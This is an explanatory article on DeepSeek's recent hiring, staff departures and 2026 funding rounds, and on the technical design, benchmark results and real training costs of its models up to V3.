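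The rule has also loosened as the company has grown. In June 2026, nine days after it received the money from its first funding round, DeepSeek announced that it wanted to at least double every department. One of the new teams builds a "harness", the software around a model that lets it do tasks such as programming. Its research posts require at least two years of research experience and papers at leading conferences, although its engineering posts have no fixed minimum. A headhunter told 字母AI that many jobs now require depth in one specialism, where a strong general record used to be enough.

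Management is changing as well. In 2024 Liang called DeepSeek entirely bottom-up. In the transcript he says that assigned work should take up no more than half of anyone's time, and that some departments now need a proper hierarchy.

### When rivals came for the team

At least five core researchers left DeepSeek between mid-2025 and mid-2026, by 字母AI's count. Guo Daya, a central figure in R1, went to ByteDance, and Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first large language model, went to Tencent. Luo Fuli, an early employee, now leads model development at the phone maker Xiaomi.

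DeepSeek's rivals were offering very high pay. ByteDance reportedly gave Guo a package worth nearly 100 million yuan, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). ByteDance had also started to compete for new graduates, with an elite programme that paid about 1.5 million yuan in 2024 and more than 6 million for some posts in 2026. When Liang began hiring beginners, he could find people whom others overlooked, but that had become much harder.

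Departures were still few. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 lists nearly 300 authors and marks ten of them, about 3%, as having left. This understates the losses, because people who left before the work on V4 don't appear. The ten also worked on some of the company's most important research, including its base models and reasoning.

Losses like these matter more to DeepSeek than to most companies. If the team is its real advantage, as Liang said in 2024, a rival can take that advantage by hiring its members one at a time. He told investors that keeping the team together was the only interest he could not compromise on.

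### Why Liang took outside money

DeepSeek had given its staff options, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. But no outsider had ever invested, so nobody knew what the options were worth. CNBC reported that the departures convinced Liang to raise money, according to 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). An outside round would put a price on the shares, and a later listing would let people sell them.

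DeepSeek added a new option pool equal to 5% of the company, worth about 17.5 billion yuan at the price of the first round. That came to about 58 million yuan for each of its roughly 300 employees. Future recruits will get part of the pool, but it was large enough to compete with ByteDance.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Started | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Completed | June 2026 | October 2026 |
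| Amount | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Company's value beforehand | About 350 billion yuan | About 500 billion yuan |
| Largest outside investors | Tencent (10 billion), battery maker CATL (5 billion) | Tencent and CATL (about 10 billion each) |
| Period before investors can sell | Five years | Three years expected |

Liang put in about 20 billion of the 51 billion yuan in the first round, and outsiders provided the other 31 billion or so. The second round resumed after the pause in July, and its target rose from at least 10 billion yuan to 100 billion. DeepSeek has not published the final amount, so the figure in the table comes from press reports. But company records confirm that the round took place and show that a partnership for the new investors holds 17.3% of DeepSeek (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*,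 2026).

Liang did not state a principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization" in either interview with Yu, although an article translated by Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China, accused him of breaking it. In 2023 he was talking to possible funders, and in 2024 he said only that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term. DeepSeek opened its first funding round 21 months later.

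He also got terms that addressed his old worry about impatient investors. Except for a state fund, all the outside investors in the first round paid into a partnership that Liang manages. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years. After both rounds, Liang's combined stake was still above 75%, according to 动察Beating.

His claim that money was never the problem has held up less well. He was right that he could not buy all the chips he wanted, and in May 2026 he told investors that spending even 20 billion yuan on them that year would be a triumph for his purchasing department. Yet within months he was raising another 100 billion, partly because his plans had grown to include a data centre in Inner Mongolia that would need about a gigawatt of power and cost far more than High-Flyer could comfortably pay. Keeping researchers had also become very expensive.

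The state has also become a part-owner. A national AI fund put about 1 billion yuan into the first round, and the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom joined the second. Liang told investors that the government would not give him a cent. That was accurate, because the fund and the operators bought shares rather than giving grants, but it is misleading about DeepSeek's independence.

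DeepSeek's stock market listing is still a plan. In September, CITIC Securities was examining DeepSeek's books but had not signed the formal agreement to prepare it for the listing, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). A company tied to CITIC then invested in the second round. DeepSeek hired a chief financial officer from the investment firm Hillhouse in September. By late October, it intended to file its prospectus at the end of 2026 and join Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, in 2027, according to 孔's *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (2026).

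## What did the first models achieve, and what did they cost?

DeepSeek released its first model, a competent programming assistant, three and a half months after it became a registered company. By the end of 2024 it had released a general model that matched the best American ones on many tests.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Used per token | Main new feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | November 2023 | Up to 33 billion | All | Training on whole software projects |
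| DeepSeek LLM | November 2023 | Up to 67 billion | All | Its own scaling laws |
| DeepSeekMoE | January 2024 | 16.4 billion | 2.8 billion | Many small experts |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | Latent attention |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | New load balancing, 8-bit training |

### Two conventional models

DeepSeek Coder writes and completes computer programs. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *DeepSeek-Coder* that they trained it on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them source code in 87 programming languages. The code came from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The team filtered the code and kept about a third of it.

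Other developers had mostly trained on separate files, but Guo and colleagues worked out which files in a project depend on which, and ordered them so that the model reads a function before the code that uses it. They also cut a piece out of the middle of half the documents and trained the model to restore it, because programmers often insert code into an existing program. When they tried this on every document, the model was best at filling gaps but worst at ordinary completion, so they settled on half.

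The largest version solved 50.3% of a set of short programming problems in eight languages, compared with 41.0% for Meta's CodeLlama, a model of about the same size. DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter version also beat CodeLlama, solving 44.7%. After further training to follow instructions, the largest version solved 69.2%, between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (64.9%) and GPT-4 (76.5%). On 180 harder problems from recent programming contests, it solved 27.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo solved 40.6%. Guo and colleagues noticed that both models did better on the earliest of these contests, so some of the answers may have been in their training data.

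Arranging files by project contributed little to this lead. In a test of completing code that depends on other files, it raised exact matches from 16.6% to 17.7% in Java and hardly at all in Python. More of the lead probably came from the amount of code used in training, since Meta had built CodeLlama by training a general model on only 500 billion more tokens of code.

DeepSeek LLM, a general model, followed at the end of the same month. Its design was close to that of Llama, Meta's open model, which most Chinese developers were copying at the time. The original part was a study of scaling laws, formulas for how best to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data. According to *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that has grown since its first version, the team tried eight budgets with about ten combinations of model and data for each, and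 arrived at:

- M = 0.1715 × C^0.5243
- D = 5.8316 × C^0.4757

DeepSeek used many small training runs to choose the settings for a very expensive one. The largest of these trials would take one A100, running at half its rated speed, about three weeks. According to the resulting formulas, a developer with ten times the computing budget should make the model about 3.3 times bigger and train it on 3.0 times as much data. Model size here is measured in arithmetic operations per token, so multiplying it by the number of training tokens gives the total number of operations. Similar formulas gave the other training settings.

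### Mixture of experts

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a conventional, or "dense", model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture of experts replaces most of these networks with sets of smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A router scores every expert for the token, picks the highest-scoring ones, and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores.

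Google had already built such models, typically with a few large experts per layer. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) split each expert into smaller ones and used more of them at a time. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, while choosing 8 out of 64 quarter-sized experts allows about 4.4 billion for the same amount of computation. They also set aside shared experts that process every token, so that the others don't each have to learn common knowledge.

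In trials with 2 billion parameters, Google's design needed experts one and a half times as large to match DeepSeek's. Models the team trained from scratch with a shared expert also did better on most benchmarks than models without one. When the team switched off the shared expert in a finished model and replaced it with an extra ordinary expert, the model's prediction error rose sharply. This is weak evidence for the design, since any model will do worse if it loses a part it was trained to rely on.

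The 16-billion-parameter version was trained on the same 2 trillion tokens as DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model and used 40% as much computation. It was better at recalling facts (64.8% against 59.7% on a trivia test) and worse at multiple-choice exams (45.0% against 48.2%). An early trial with 145 billion parameters roughly matched the dense 67-billion-parameter model using 28.5% as much computation.

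Almost every layer of V3 has one shared expert and 256 others. Each token uses the shared expert and eight of the others, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's dense Qwen model, which has 72 billion parameters, and 2,448 billion for Meta's largest Llama model, which has 405 billion.

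The design saves computation but not memory, because all the experts must stay loaded in case they are needed for the next token. To generate V3's answers for customers, DeepSeek uses groups of at least 320 GPUs. Such a model is therefore cheapest to run for a company with enough users to keep all the experts in use.

### Keeping the experts evenly loaded

Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little and the GPUs that hold them sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the model's training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text.

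DeepSeek's researchers published an alternative in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), and V3 uses it. Each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing which experts to use. After every training step, the program lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of each underused one by the same amount. Suppose expert A scores 0.60 for a token and expert B scores 0.58, but A has been overloaded for 30 steps and its bias has fallen to −0.03. A now counts as 0.57, so the token goes to B. The bias affects only this choice, so B's output still counts in proportion to its original score of 0.58.

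In a trial with a model about the size of V2, the change raised the score on school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 74.5% and on programming problems from 40.2% to 46.3%, while the score on a general-knowledge test fell by about a point. The method's name is a slight exaggeration, since V3 keeps a very small penalty to prevent extreme cases. In smaller trials, a penalty worked just as well as the bias when it measured balance over a whole batch of texts instead of within each text. The benefit seems to come from letting experts specialise, so that a text about chemistry can use some experts heavily as long as other texts use the rest.

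### Latent attention

V2 added the other large saving, multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. For every token it has processed, a standard model stores a key, used to calculate how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information passed to them. It stores a separate pair in every layer for each attention head, a unit that detects particular kinds of relation between tokens. With long texts and many users, these keys and values take up much of the GPUs' memory.

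With latent attention, the model stores one short vector per token and layer, from which it can recover the keys and values for all the heads. It learns how to compress them during training. A small extra vector records the token's position. The dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* give the saving:

| | Standard attention | Latent attention |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per token and layer | 2 × 128 heads × 128 = 32,768 | 512 + 64 = 576 |
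| Memory per layer, at 2 bytes each | 65,536 bytes | 1,152 bytes |
| Memory over 61 layers | 4.0 megabytes | 70 kilobytes |
| Memory for a text of 128,000 tokens | 512 gigabytes | 9 gigabytes |

That is a 57-fold reduction, but by then most large models had replaced standard attention with a version in which groups of heads share their keys and values. The advantage over those models is smaller. Zhao and colleagues give 328 kilobytes per token for the Qwen model and 516 for the largest Llama, about five and seven times as much as V3.

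The survey reports that V2 produced text 5.76 times as fast as the 67-billion-parameter model and attributes the speedup to latent attention. Mixture of experts must have helped too, because V2 uses less than a third as many parameters per token.

### The price war of 2024

DeepSeek passed the saving on by offering V2 at about 1 yuan (14 US cents) per million tokens. Yu put this at one-seventh the cost of Llama 3 70B and one-seventieth the cost of GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu AI, another Chinese start-up, cut prices five days later, though Liang said it did so only for an entry-level product. He said ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek's price with a flagship model. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed.

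Liang told Yu that he had not meant to start a price war and was surprised that customers cared so much about price. He said that DeepSeek had worked out its costs and added a small margin, and that he had not expected larger companies with higher costs to sell at a loss.

A rough calculation supports him. V2 needs about 42 billion operations to read a token, two for each parameter it uses. An H800 running at 30% of its rated speed could read about 25 million tokens an hour and earn 25 yuan, or $3.50, when renting one cost around $2 an hour. Writing text is slower, and the calculation assumes the GPU is always busy, so the real margin would have been thinner. By 2026 the margin had grown much larger.

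### What V3 could do

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with a larger share of mathematics and code than V2 had. These are its scores, in per cent, against the leading models of 2024:

| Test | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
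| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 24.5 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 17.1 |

V3 was clearly the best open model and about level with the closed ones, ahead in mathematics and behind Anthropic's Claude in software repair. The table leaves out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. V3's lead in mathematics is also partly due to DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1, an early version of which wrote many of the worked solutions that V3 learned from in its last stage of training.

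### Where the $5.576 million comes from

The engineers counted V3's training in GPU-hours, each meaning one GPU working for one hour, and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, to make it a useful assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
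| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total of 2,788,000 GPU hours is consistent with the size of the cluster. Divided among 2,048 GPUs, it comes to 1,361 hours each, or just under 57 days. Pre-training alone would take 54 days, which agrees with DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months.

The amount of computation also fits the reported GPU time. At 250 billion operations per token, 14.8 trillion tokens need about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, so each GPU would have had to perform about 386 trillion per second. That is about 39% of Nvidia's rated speed for the H800 in 16-bit arithmetic, a good but believable figure. DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed, and scheduled the work so that GPUs exchanged data while they calculated. Spreading the experts over many servers creates so much traffic that the GPUs would otherwise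 have spent about as long communicating as computing.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a general formula to V3's size and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, an outside estimate that is also close to DeepSeek's figure. So there is little reason to doubt that one training run of V3 took about as much computing as DeepSeek said.

### What the figure leaves out

The figure covers only the official training run. Its main omission, which DeepSeek itself stated, is "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model with and without some feature to see whether it helps.

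The V3 report describes several of these experiments. DeepSeek trained models about the size of V2 with and without the new load balancing, with and without a technique for predicting two tokens at once, and in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Each run used roughly 0.5 to 1 trillion tokens, and together they would have taken nearly a fifth as much computation as pre-training V3. That total covers only the experiments DeepSeek chose to publish, and papers rarely include failed ideas.

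The cost of training the early version of R1 that wrote V3's worked solutions is probably missing too. Five thousand GPU-hours is less than two and a half hours on the whole cluster, which seems far too short to include that training.

The V3 cost figure also excludes salaries. Tom's Hardware, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that some DeepSeek researchers earn over $1.3 million. If that is annual pay, paying five of them for a year would cost more than the V3 training run.

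The published figure is based on a rental price, which includes some of the cluster's cost, but only for the hours the run took. DeepSeek had to have the machines before and after it. At a plausible $30,000 per H800, 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure, not counting servers and networking.

### How a training run became a company's budget

The figure drew worldwide attention only in January 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1. CNBC's *DeepSeek’s hardware spend could be as high as $500 million* reported that many in the industry and on Wall Street were focused on "a single number: $6 million". Fortune (2025) reported on 27 January that DeepSeek said it had made R1 in two months for under $6 million, a small fraction of what o1 had reportedly cost OpenAI. But the two months and the money were for V3. R1 was built on V3's base model, and the figure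 did not cover the further training it needed.

The paper said that the $6 million excluded earlier research, and NBC New York, carrying CNBC's story, quoted that caveat. Even so, it was easy to treat the figure as everything DeepSeek had spent and compare it with the budgets of American companies, which include buildings full of chips. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI unit, addressed the figure in a February interview that Fortune (2025) covered. He said DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final training round and was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve". Hassabis was defending the spending of a competitor, Google, but he was right that the figure covered only the final round.

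The best-known estimates of total spending come from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who put the servers at $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. OODA Loop repeats the analysis but gives $1.3 billion for the servers. All these totals rely on the uncertain count of about 50,000 GPUs and include chips that served High-Flyer's trading and DeepSeek's customers. They therefore overstate the cost of developing V3 about as badly as $5.576 million understates it. The real cost, including the cluster, the experiments and two years of salaries, was probably between several tens of millions of dollars and a few hundred million.

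V3 was still efficient. In the fairest comparison, between single training runs, it needed about a tenth as much computation per token as the largest Llama model and beat it on most tests.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and the V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, in April 2026. It remains one of the leading developers of open-weight models, at least by use. For a week in October 2026, a version of its small V4.1-Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Low prices probably explain that as much as ability does.
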